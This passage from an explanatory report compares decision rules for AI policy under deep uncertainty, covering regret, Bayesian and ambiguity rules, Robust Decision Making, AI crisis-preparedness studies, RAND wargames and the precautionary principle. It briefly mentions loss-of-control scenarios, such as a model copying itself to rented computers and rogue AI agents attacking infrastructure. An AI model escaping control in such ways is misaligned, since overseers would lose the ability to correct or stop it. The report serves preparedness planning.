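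TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule for elected decision-makers, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and say that RAND's policy analysts used it a lot. A public inquiry would ask what else the government could have done. But a government that follows the rule has to believe that its list of policies is the right standard of comparison. It also has to treat 25 points of avoidable loss as equally serious in every future, including one where the country has already lost a great deal.

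### Equal weights and tolerable losses

Another approach, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to treat the futures as equally likely because nobody has shown that one is likelier than another. The government averages each policy's losses across the n futures, Σₛ L(a, s) / n, and chooses the policy with the lowest average. Wait averages 40, Prepare 20 and Restrict 25, so the government chooses Prepare. To use this rule, the government has to believe that each of the three futures has a one-in-three chance, which is a definite forecast even if its only basis is ignorance.

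Satisficing means looking for a policy that is good enough rather than the best one. The government sets a maximum tolerable loss T and accepts any policy for which L(a, s) ≤ T in every future. If T is 30, only Restrict passes. If T is 45, Prepare passes too, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If T is below 30, no policy passes, so the government has to raise T, look for another policy or accept a loss above T in at least one future.

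Satisficing requires a judgement about what a society can bear, which elected politicians are arguably better placed to make than forecasters. But a minister who has seen the table knows that setting the limit at 30 amounts to choosing Restrict. The limit has more authority if the government sets it before anyone calculates the losses. Even then, a policy fails if its losses exceed the limit in just one future, however improbable.

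### Changes that should not matter

One way to compare such rules is to list conditions a sensible rule should satisfy and check which rules meet them. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early study of this kind. Each rule above gives an awkward answer after some seemingly irrelevant change to the example.

Suppose an adviser adds a fourth policy, Halt, which bans all training of new AI models. It loses 60 under slow progress, 40 under continued progress and 5 under rapid progress. The smallest possible loss under rapid progress falls from 20 to 5, so Prepare's regret there rises from 25 to 40 and Restrict's from 0 to 15. Restrict's greatest regret is still the 30 it has under slow progress, and Halt's is 60. Adding Halt therefore moves the government from Prepare to Restrict, even though it doesn't choose Halt.

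Removing a policy can also change the result. If the government rules out Wait and never considers Halt, Prepare and Restrict tie, each with a greatest regret of 25. A defender of the rule could reply that voters do judge a government against the options it turned down, so a new option should count. That may be true, but the rule gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list, since a campaigner who wants Restrict only has to get Halt considered.

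The equal-weights rule has a similar problem with the list of futures. Suppose the scenario team splits rapid progress into two futures, one in which American companies lead and one in which Chinese companies lead, with the same losses in both. Each of the four futures now has a weight of one quarter, which implicitly raises the probability of rapid progress from a third to a half. The average loss is now (5 + 10 + 45 + 45) / 4 = 26.25 for Prepare and (30 + 25 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 23.75 for Restrict. The government switches to Restrict, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

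The worst-loss rule stops working when something terrible could happen regardless of policy. If an AI disaster abroad could cause the country a loss of 100 whatever its government had done, all three policies would have a worst loss of 100, and the rule could not distinguish between them. A refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst losses, which would select Restrict again. But if the disaster caused a loss of 101 under Restrict and 100 under the others, even the refined rule would reject Restrict because of that one-point difference.

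| Rule | Halt joins the list | Rapid progress becomes two futures | The disaster abroad joins the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst loss | Restrict, as before | Restrict, as before | All policies tie |
| Smallest greatest regret | Changes to Restrict | Prepare, as before | Prepare, as before |
| Equal weights | Prepare, as before | Changes to Restrict | Prepare, as before |
| Satisficing with a limit of 45 | Same policies pass | Same policies pass | No policy passes |

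The middle column makes three of the rules look safer than they are because both halves of the divided future have the same losses. Suppose instead that Prepare loses 30 in one half and 60 in the other, while Restrict loses 20 in both. Prepare's greatest regret is then 40, so the regret rule also switches to Restrict, and Prepare no longer meets a limit of 45. Any of these rules can be sensitive to how finely the scenario team divides the future, but only the equal-weights rule reacts when the division leaves the losses unchanged.

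### The Bayesian reply

To a Bayesian, these difficulties all come from refusing to state probabilities. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in 1926 that a person's degree of belief in something is the extent to which she is prepared to act on it. Someone who will bet on an event at odds of 2 to 1 but no worse is treating its probability as one third.

Betting also shows why a person's probabilities have to be consistent. Suppose a minister will pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if AI progress is rapid, and £70 for one that pays £100 if it isn't. Her prices imply probabilities of 40 and 70 percent, which add up to 110 percent. If she buys both tickets, exactly one will pay, so she spends £110 to receive £100 whether or not progress is rapid.

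In 1954 Savage derived probabilities from choices in general, not only from bets. Under one of his postulates, a person must be able to rank all her options consistently, so that if she prefers Prepare over Restrict and Restrict over Halt, she also prefers Prepare over Halt. Under another, the sure-thing principle, if two options have the same result in some future, that result shouldn't affect her choice between them. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy these and a few further postulates behaves as though she had a probability for every future and minimised her expected loss.

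The postulates explain two of the failures above. People who decide by regret have no complete ranking of their options, as Ellsberg pointed out in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which is why Halt could change the choice. The worst-loss rule breaks the sure-thing principle, since a disaster that does the same damage under every policy affects which policy is chosen. The problem with equal weights disappears if the government has real probabilities. If it gives rapid progress a one-third chance, it will divide that third between the two versions of rapid progress, and its choice will stay the same.

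Savage helped to introduce minimax rules, which minimise a maximum, but later lost faith in them. In the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he classed them among the "ill-founded" devices of a rival school of statistics and argued that careful study of which options are worth considering leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

The Bayesian reply also gives a practical reason to state probabilities explicitly. A government that makes no plans for rapid progress acts as if rapid progress were improbable, whatever it says in public. Writing the probability down lets others challenge it. An analyst can also work backwards from a policy to the probabilities that would justify it.

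But coherence alone cannot settle a dispute between experts. An adviser who gives slow progress a 90 percent chance, continued progress 8 percent and rapid progress 2 percent gets an expected loss of 3.6 for Wait and 6.2 for Prepare, so she recommends Wait. Another, who gives rapid progress 60 percent and the other two futures 20 percent each, gets expected losses of 30 for Prepare and 23 for Restrict, so he recommends Restrict. Both advisers obey every postulate. The government could average their probabilities, but it would need a reason for the weight it gives each adviser, and there is little evidence for judging AGI forecasters.

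The demand for a complete ranking is also open to question. If preferring an option just means choosing it, a person will always have a preference, because she has to choose something. But if it means judging the option better, she may have no view. The reference entry *Decision Theory* draws this distinction and reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements. Savage's theory is about the choices of one person, and a cabinet is even less likely to have a complete ranking.

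### Known and unknown odds

Ellsberg attacked the Bayesian position with a thought experiment. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if the next ball drawn is a colour you bet on. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

People very often chose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No set of probabilities can explain both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. Yellow wins under either bet in the second case, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red. The choices make sense if people prefer known odds. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. "Black or yellow" has a chance of exactly two thirds, but the chance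 of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third.

Neither Wald's rule nor Savage's regret rule explains this pattern. Every bet can leave the player with nothing, so the worst results are equal, and the greatest regrets are equal too. People in the experiment seemed to consider how well they knew the odds, which those rules ignore.

Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, but some people stood by theirs after he explained which postulate they were breaking. He counted Savage among them, at least when he last tested him. A later survey, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), describes this dislike of unknown odds as ubiquitous in the real world. A Bayesian can still call it a common mistake, but Ellsberg saw no obvious reason why these people should do worse in the long run.

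Ellsberg distinguished a person's best estimate of a probability from her confidence in that estimate. He expected confidence to be low where evidence is scarce or unreliable, or where people's expectations differ widely, and gave the results of research and development as an example. Forecasts of transformative AI fit these conditions well. A minister might accept 30 percent as her best estimate of the chance of rapid progress and still ask what would happen if that estimate was badly wrong.

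### Using a range of probabilities

A government can answer that question by working with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose it considers any chance of rapid progress between 10 and 60 percent reasonable, and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two futures. A range this wide is not unusual: the experts' estimates for the Millennium Prize Problems were just as far apart. The expected losses for three points in the government's range are:

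| Policy | Rapid progress at 10% | Rapid progress at 30% | Rapid progress at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 19 | 37 | 64 |
| Prepare | 11.25 | 18.75 | 30 |
| Restrict | 26.75 | 25.25 | 23 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave such ranges a formal basis in their 1989 paper on maxmin expected utility. For each policy a, the government finds the highest expected loss that any acceptable probability distribution P produces, maxₚ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s), and chooses the policy with the lowest such loss. Here the highest expected losses are 64 for Wait, 30 for Prepare and 26.75 for Restrict, so the government chooses Restrict. If the range ran only from 10 to 30 percent, the figures would be 37, 18.75 and 26.75, and the government would choose Prepare.

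This rule is less extreme than Wald's because it is based on the worst reasonable probabilities, not the worst future. If the set contained every conceivable probability, the two rules would be the same. If it contained only one probability for each future, the government would minimize expected loss.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also answered the charge that people without a single probability distribution must choose incoherently. They kept the requirement for a complete and consistent ranking, so adding Halt to the list cannot change the choice between the other policies. They replaced the Bayesian independence condition with a weaker one, under which a preference between two options must stay the same only when both are mixed with the same guaranteed outcome. They also assumed that people value hedging. For example, a person who doesn't know the mix of red and black balls in an urn can toss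 a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. They proved that people who meet these conditions and a few standard ones choose as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its worst expected result across that set.

The betting argument also loses some force because it assumes that a person will buy and sell a ticket at the same price. A minister could refuse to pay more than £10 for a ticket that pays £100 if progress is rapid, and refuse to sell it for less than £60. Between those prices she declines to trade, and nobody can use this ticket to force a certain loss on her. But a government cannot decline to have a policy, because if it does nothing, it has chosen Wait.

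An even more cautious approach is to choose one option over another only if it looks at least as good under every probability in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes such a choice from one that is better only when judged by the worst expected result. Prepare has a lower expected loss than Wait throughout the government's range, so advisers whose estimates all fall within it can agree to reject Wait. They may still disagree about Prepare and Restrict, because Prepare looks better at 30 percent and Restrict looks better at 60.

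Under Ellsberg's own rule, the worst case counts for more when the government is less confident in its best estimate. The government chooses a number ρ between 0 and 1 for its confidence in that estimate. It multiplies a policy's expected loss under the estimate by ρ, multiplies the policy's worst expected loss in the range by 1 − ρ, and adds the two. With a best estimate of 30 percent, Prepare and Restrict tie when ρ is one third. A less confident government chooses Restrict, and a more confident one chooses Prepare. Ellsberg illustrated his rule with ρ values of one quarter and three quarters, which would lead to different policies here.

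He also warned that the rule tends to favour the status quo, because people think they know the odds of carrying on as before. They can be wrong, because leaving the law unchanged doesn't keep risk constant when the technology keeps changing. In the AI example, Wait leaves existing rules alone, but its expected loss varies more across the range than that of either alternative.

A government that uses a range of probabilities still has to set its limits. With the lower end at 10 percent, the worst-case choice changes from Prepare to Restrict once the upper end passes about 51 percent. One alarmed adviser could therefore determine the policy if the government accepted every estimate it received. The government has to believe that probabilities outside its range are unreasonable, and it should be able to explain why. Choosing Restrict as a precaution also means accepting an expected loss 6.5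 points higher than Prepare's if the government's best estimate of 30 percent is right.

### Finding a policy on which the rules agree

The choice of rule matters less if the government can improve one of its policies. Suppose it adds to Prepare an emergency power to restrict AI development quickly if progress speeds up. The power adds three points to the loss under slow or continued progress but subtracts twenty under rapid progress, so the losses become 8, 13 and 25. The new policy has the lowest maximum loss (25), maximum regret (8) and average loss (about 15), and it stays within a limit of 30. An adviser who is almost certain of slow progress would still choose Wait, but advisers who disagreed over Prepare and Restrict would now choose the new policy.

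Searching for such improvements is a central part of Robust Decision Making, which uses computers to test policies across many futures. The improvement in this example depends on the figure of 25, which the government would achieve only if it noticed the acceleration and used its emergency power in time.

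## How is a policy tested against many scenarios?

In Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, planners start with a proposed policy and look for futures in which it would fail. Planners usually start with a prediction instead, either a best estimate of the future or one set of probabilities, and choose the policy that does best under it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim of RDM as improving decisions rather than predictions.

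Starting from the policies rather than a prediction reduces how much the experts have to agree on. In the example with Wait, Prepare and Restrict, if slow and continued progress are again equally likely, Prepare has a lower expected loss than Restrict as long as the chance of rapid progress is below about 44 percent. To choose between the two, a minister only has to decide whether that chance is above or below 44 percent, not settle on an exact figure. Two advisers who put it at 10 and 35 percent would both prefer Prepare to Restrict.

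### From a proposal to its weak points

An RDM study begins by framing the decision. Officials, analysts and the people affected list the measures the government could take, the factors it cannot control and the outcomes it cares about. They also need a model, usually a computer model, of how the measures and outside factors together produce the outcomes.

The emergency power added to Prepare, for example, helps only if the government uses it before rapid progress does serious harm. Suppose the harm comes between 0 and 24 months after the first signs of acceleration, the government needs between 0 and 12 months to notice those signs, and the legal procedure takes another three months. The model's only rule is that the plan fails whenever noticing the signs and completing the procedure together take longer than the harm takes to arrive.

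The analyst then computes, say, 10,000 futures spread evenly over the two ranges, and the plan fails in about 3,750 of them. The even spread is used only so that no part of the ranges goes unexamined. It doesn't reflect how likely each future is, so 37.5 percent is not the plan's chance of failing.

In the next step, scenario discovery, an algorithm searches the results for a short description of the futures in which the plan failed. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, repeatedly trims thin slices of the range where failures are rare, until it is left with a small region where failures are common. In the example, it might stop at "less than nine months' warning". About 3,750 futures fit that description, and the plan fails in about 3,125 of them, or 83 percent. Those 3,125 futures also make up 83 percent of all the failures.

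Analysts want both percentages to be high, but raising one often lowers the other. If the description also requires that the government take more than three months to notice, the plan fails in 94 percent of the futures that fit, but those futures now include only 71 percent of the failures. People have to choose between the two descriptions, and they may prefer the shorter one because a minister can remember it.

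A region found in this way is also a scenario, but it is defined by where a particular plan fails, whereas GO-Science wrote its scenarios before anyone had a particular policy to test. Officials can use it to see what to repair in the plan. Requiring companies to report signs of acceleration might cut the time to notice by two thirds, which would reduce the failures from 3,750 to about 2,100. If Parliament instead approved the power in advance, it would save the three months and reduce the failures to 2,500. With both changes, the plan would fail in about 830 futures, all with less than four months' warning.

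The repairs have drawbacks, since a power approved in advance is easier to use by mistake against harmless systems. RDM analysts therefore show the outcomes side by side, in this case the failures avoided and the false alarms risked, and let officials weigh them. The analysts then test the revised plan again, perhaps with new futures that its critics propose.

### The Colorado River study

The best-known large application concerns the Colorado River, which supplies cities and farms across the dry American Southwest. In 2012, two colleagues of the RAND researcher Robert Lempert helped the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many of the river's dams, to study the basin's next fifty years, according to Scientia's profile *Dr Robert Lempert*. The seven states that share the river also took part.

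Lempert (2016) reports that the analysts tested strategies over 24,000 alternative paths into the future and scored the results on 26 measures of performance, which covered water supply, energy, the economy, the environment and recreation. Scoring a single strategy on every measure along every path would produce 624,000 results, far more than a committee could read.

The analysts used scenario discovery to identify, from those results, the conditions under which the strategies were vulnerable. They could then suggest portfolios of responses that worked across a wide range of futures, arranged so that managers would act, monitor and respond as conditions changed.

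The study is good evidence that a public body can use the method from start to finish on a contested problem. It does not yet show that the resulting decisions were better than those ordinary planning would have produced, because the fifty-year period runs until about 2060 and nobody can observe what the states would have done otherwise.

The analysts also had an advantage that AI policy lacks, in that their client already relied on the river simulation they used, RiverWare. The parties could disagree about future rainfall or demand and still accept the model's results for the reservoirs under any given set of figures.

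### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, a small team in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, tried to apply the principles of RDM to AI. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues used people's judgement instead of a simulation model. They asked what a government would have to be able to do in each of a range of crises.

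They argue that it is easier to work out how a government would respond to an AI crisis than how likely the crisis is. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those expected less than once in 100,000 years, so it can miss an AI crisis whose odds nobody knows. But officials can imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers and work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power they could use to shut it down.

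The team chose four classes of threat and gave each of them three yes-or-no axes:

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
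| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Is the AI in few hands? |
| AI and cyberattack | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the AI in few hands? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no axes give eight combinations in each of the four classes, or 32 in total. The team tried to fill every combination with a scenario from published work. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have stayed empty. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe. It wanted the scenarios to be as different as possible, regardless of how likely they were.

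The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with something to act on. "Contain × deployment", for example, means cutting off AI systems that are already in use. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared for it?
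- Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

Mengesha and colleagues had raters score each capability on two three-point scales. The effectiveness scale runs from no noticeable difference to a change in the course of the crisis. The harm scale rates how using the capability affects others, from only money and effort spent to damage that lasts for years. The scales are coarse because there were few raters, and they could rank capabilities roughly more reliably than they could measure them precisely.

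A capability's value depends on when the government uses it, so the rater divides each scenario into moments. The rater then scores the capability at the first moment that meets three conditions: the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could still reach its target. For example, a power to cut off computing may be very effective in the first hour but get a low rating because nobody would realise until the third day that it was needed.

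From the ratings, the team calculated the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfied each of five rules:

| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if it... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is needed, helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
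| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a crisis that threatens human existence |

Institutional mobilisation (bringing the responsible bodies into action) and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which institutional mobilisation satisfied in only one of the 28 scenarios (4 percent). "Contain × deployment" had the highest share, satisfying the rule in nine scenarios (32 percent). Coordination seems to help a little in many crises, while cutting off deployed systems seems to resolve a few of them.

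Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore act before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. It could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and check which contacts in AI companies and allied regulators it would depend on. Both steps are inexpensive and hard to object to. But the rules' agreement on these steps is weaker support than it looks, because the rules overlap. Any scenario that counts under the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also counts under the no-regret rule, and the worst-case rule applies the load-bearing rule to just seven scenarios. All five rules also use the same ratings, so one mistaken rating can affect every column.

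The ratings may favour coordination in particular, because raters judge each capability as if any later capabilities it relies on are in place. A crisis committee therefore gets credit for a response that other people carry out. If the government has no means of cutting off a runaway system, the committee could meet promptly and still achieve little.

The pilot's figures suggest this problem is present. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of those 12 were missing. Loss-of-control crises also left the least room for improvisation, with a gap of 62 percent between what the scenarios required and what a government could assemble on the spot. The gap was 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattack. For loss of control and concentration of power, a few inexpensive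 measures may be worth very little until the rest are in place.

These figures are all weak evidence so far, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Rating all 65 capabilities once against each of the 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, each with up to five answers. Mengesha and colleagues treat their ranking as tentative and offer it mainly to show how the method works. They also tried using language models as raters, but say that researchers would have to check such ratings against expert judgement before relying on them.

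More raters would not fix every weakness, though. Each scenario counts equally, so a team that added five more cyberattacks would raise the priority of whatever stops cyberattacks. This is the equal-weights problem again, which the paper acknowledges. More seriously, every scenario in the collection is a crisis. The ratings cover the harm a capability does when a government uses it, but not the expense of maintaining it through decades in which nothing happens. In the earlier example, Prepare lost 5 points under slow progress because of that expense. Without scenarios in which no crisis occurs, the collection cannot show whether a government is preparing too much.

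The team compared its scenarios with GO-Science's five worlds for 2030 and found that each scenario could occur in at least two of those worlds. Only 14 percent of the scenarios fitted the world called Slow Burn. The paper concludes that the capabilities are "no-regret under the government's own declared uncertainty". That overstates the result, because a no-regret measure usually means one that is worth its cost in every scenario considered. A capability that is useful in two worlds could be wasted money in the other three.

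### What players asked for in RAND's games

RAND instead collects judgements by putting people into a simulated crisis. Its Infinite Potential games last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. Players hear about an AI emergency, discuss what to do, and then get a second briefing, in which the situation has usually worsened. Note-takers record the questions most important to the discussion, the capabilities players wished they had, and the prepared plans they found missing. Girven, one of the researchers, counts 52 sessions of nine scenarios within about a year.

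*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a session, covering four games from 2025. The players played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

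Before that second briefing, players were torn between two incompatible responses. They wanted to confront China if it had attacked, but they needed its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They asked above all for a faster way to find out who was responsible. They then looked for a robust policy, though they didn't call it that or do the calculations, by seeking steps that made sense whatever the answer was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

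Between October 2025 and February 2026, RAND ran 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios to identify the capabilities and playbooks Europe would need if AGI advanced faster than the rules for it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes separate exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis.

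Another 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, dealt with economic and social disruption. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included people who had served in government, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy researchers and think-tank staff. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that in nearly every game they warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also worried that income-tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose, and that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no easy answer on competition with China, because both rapid adoption and delay seemed dangerous.

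To address these concerns, the report recommends that governments track the labour market in real time and approve emergency spending in advance, to begin when job losses pass a set level. Governments should also be able to test frontier AI themselves instead of relying on the companies' reports, and have a plan for dealing with a dominant AI firm. The report also recommends that governments test shorter working weeks and universal basic income before a crisis leaves no time to deliberate, and that countries coordinate how they tax AI.

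The games show what experienced people would want to know and which tools they would use, but they are not evidence of what would happen. Because the designers choose the crisis, players who warn of mass job losses in an economic-crisis game are partly repeating the premise, and 26 games with similar premises are not 26 independent observations. The designers also prepare both turns in advance, so a wise response in the first doesn't prevent the trouble in the second, and the game cannot show whether the response would have worked.

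A different group of players could also give different advice about the same crisis. Of the 50 people in the four robot games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In another series of games, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to later analysis of more games. More games would show more reliably what players recommend, but not what those recommendations would achieve.

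### Can the method do without a trusted model?

An AI study on the scale of the Colorado one would need agreed measures of success, ratings from many independent experts, a public body that owned the results and, above all, a model that people on different sides would trust to show how policies change outcomes. None of these exists yet. Mengesha and colleagues found no UK body responsible for working out which AI capabilities departments collectively need.

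Economists can supply parts of such a test. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world where AI remains a tool with one where it works autonomously, through 2045. Forgoing the autonomous world would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth on average between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. Supporters and opponents of restrictions can debate that figure. But the model doesn't include the benefits of safety, so it can't show whether a given restriction would produce them.

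Analysts using RDM run a model to work out what follows from each set of assumptions, so the model doesn't have to predict well. If experts have rival models, analysts can run the policy through all of them. A simple model can be enough to find a plan's weak points, as in the one-rule example of the emergency power. But more runs won't reveal a danger that every model omits. If nobody knows whether licensing would make AI companies more careful or more secretive, a computer could still produce 24,000 futures from a guess about it, but the precision of the results would be misleading.

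Without a model, analysts can still ask experts how a policy would fare in each scenario. CFG did this in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, which recommends twenty measures that CFG judges to perform well in all five of its scenarios. However, CFG used the same scenarios to find the measures and to test them, so the test was easier to pass than one with scenarios the team had not seen. A critic could make the test harder by writing a sixth scenario to defeat as many of the twenty measures as possible, which is the simplest part of RDM to copy.

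Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. The answers could fill some of the gaps in a model. They would be opinions from a field with little record of success, but analysts could enter them as ranges and check whether the choice of policy depends on them.

How much of the method can be used therefore depends on the question. Whether a government could shut down a dangerous system in time depends on who notices the danger, who has the authority to act and how long each step takes. Officials can work through these steps without a large simulation, and they can measure some of the delays in a drill. But the choice between Prepare and Restrict depends on how companies, rival states and the technology would respond over ten years. Scenarios can show what each side assumes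 about those responses, but until both sides accept the same model, the losses in a table like the one for Wait, Prepare and Restrict will remain estimates that either side can reject.

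## When does precaution justify acting on thin evidence?

A government may have to act on AI before both sides accept any model of what its policies would do. Regulators of chemicals and pollution have long faced the same problem. For example, they often disregarded the possible dangers of asbestos because scientists had not proved that it caused lung disease. When the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites such failures as one of the main motives for the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

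### The parts of a precautionary rule

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. The damage condition sets how bad the possible harm has to be. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between an activity and that harm. The remedy is what to do if both conditions hold.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. It applies when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. It requires less than "full scientific certainty" about the threat, but doesn't specify how much less. The remedy is modest, since it only bars governments from using uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They can still postpone a measure because it costs too much.

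Strong versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that regulation should apply by default when a product or activity poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if nobody fully understands the threat. The damage condition is close to the Rio Declaration's, but here a company that wants to go ahead must justify doing so. The rule's strictness depends on what the company must show. Defenders usually ask for proof up to some threshold, not certainty.

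Three AI proposals show how much the choice of version matters. Compulsory incident reporting requires AI companies to tell a public body when a system causes serious harm or nearly does. Licensing of frontier training requires a company to get permission before it trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A moratorium forbids all such training for a fixed period or until some condition is met.

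Principle 15 was written for the environment, but a government could apply the same wording to AI. It would support incident reporting, which costs little and improves the evidence. It would also rule out uncertainty about the danger as an argument against licensing or a moratorium. But supporters of either measure would still have to show that it was cost-effective, which is much harder for a moratorium because it also stops useful systems.

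In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence controls on the activity. On this scale, incident reporting needs less evidence than licensing or a moratorium. The justified response may also differ between harms. The evidence on AI-assisted hacking might already justify some controls, while the thinner evidence on loss of control might justify only research and disclosure.

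### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein, an American law professor, does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that regulation creates risks too, so this rule, applied consistently, would forbid both regulating and doing nothing.

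One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost of a stricter limit, though seemingly cautious, would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power could lead a country to burn more coal, and long drug trials protect some patients while others die waiting for a drug that works.

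The same thing happens with the invented losses for Wait, Prepare and Restrict. A government that rules out any policy that could lose more than 20 points has to reject all three, but it still needs a policy. A moratorium on frontier training could delay medical discoveries or push developers into countries with weaker security. Without a moratorium, a company might train a system that nobody can control. If both dangers are plausible, the strong version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein describes forbids both imposing a moratorium and not imposing one.

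Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who has just read about an AI-designed pathogen may not think of the disease that a delayed drug would have cured. The bias can also work the other way. An investor who already counts on rapid AI progress may see a moratorium as a loss and give little thought to an accident that has never happened.

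Sachs replies that American law already applies strong precaution without paralysis. A company has to get Food and Drug Administration approval before selling a new drug, so it has a good reason to study the drug's risks. The 1976 law on toxic chemicals put the burden on the government instead, and in 2011 basic toxicity data were still missing for the vast majority of chemicals in everyday products. Sachs adds that a strong rule can allow for benefits, for example by requiring the company to prove that they outweigh the costs.

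This is a good defence of licensing as a way to obtain evidence because the legislature has already decided whose risks need justifying. A drug company must show that its product is safe enough, but nobody has to show that patients will be safe while they wait for it. The strong version can therefore guide a regulator in running a licensing system, but lawmakers need another reason to set one up. Sachs also concedes that the strong version should not govern every risk.

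Other defenders say that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the precautionary principle, since most versions apply only to severe dangers and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) reports a more formal objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argues that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule once someone states it precisely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics answer that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and some idea of their relative likelihood. Governments turn to precaution mostly when they lack these things.

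### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, proposed in 2006 that a government should minimise its worst loss only in special circumstances. He adapted four conditions from Rawls:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or estimates of them are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees.
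- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A family pays a premium it will hardly miss to avoid a loss it couldn't bear. The cautious choice must also have an acceptable worst case, because the reason to choose it is to guarantee an acceptable outcome.

For the most serious AI risks, the first condition largely holds, because there is little to test forecasts of AGI against. The fourth is more open to dispute, but researchers can at least describe mechanisms by which an AI system might escape control. Most of the argument over a moratorium concerns the second condition. In the invented example, Restrict has a worst loss of 30, compared with 45 for Prepare, but it gives up 25 points if progress is slow. Losing those points may matter little to a government if they represent slightly cheaper software, but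 it will matter a great deal if they represent treatments for cancer.

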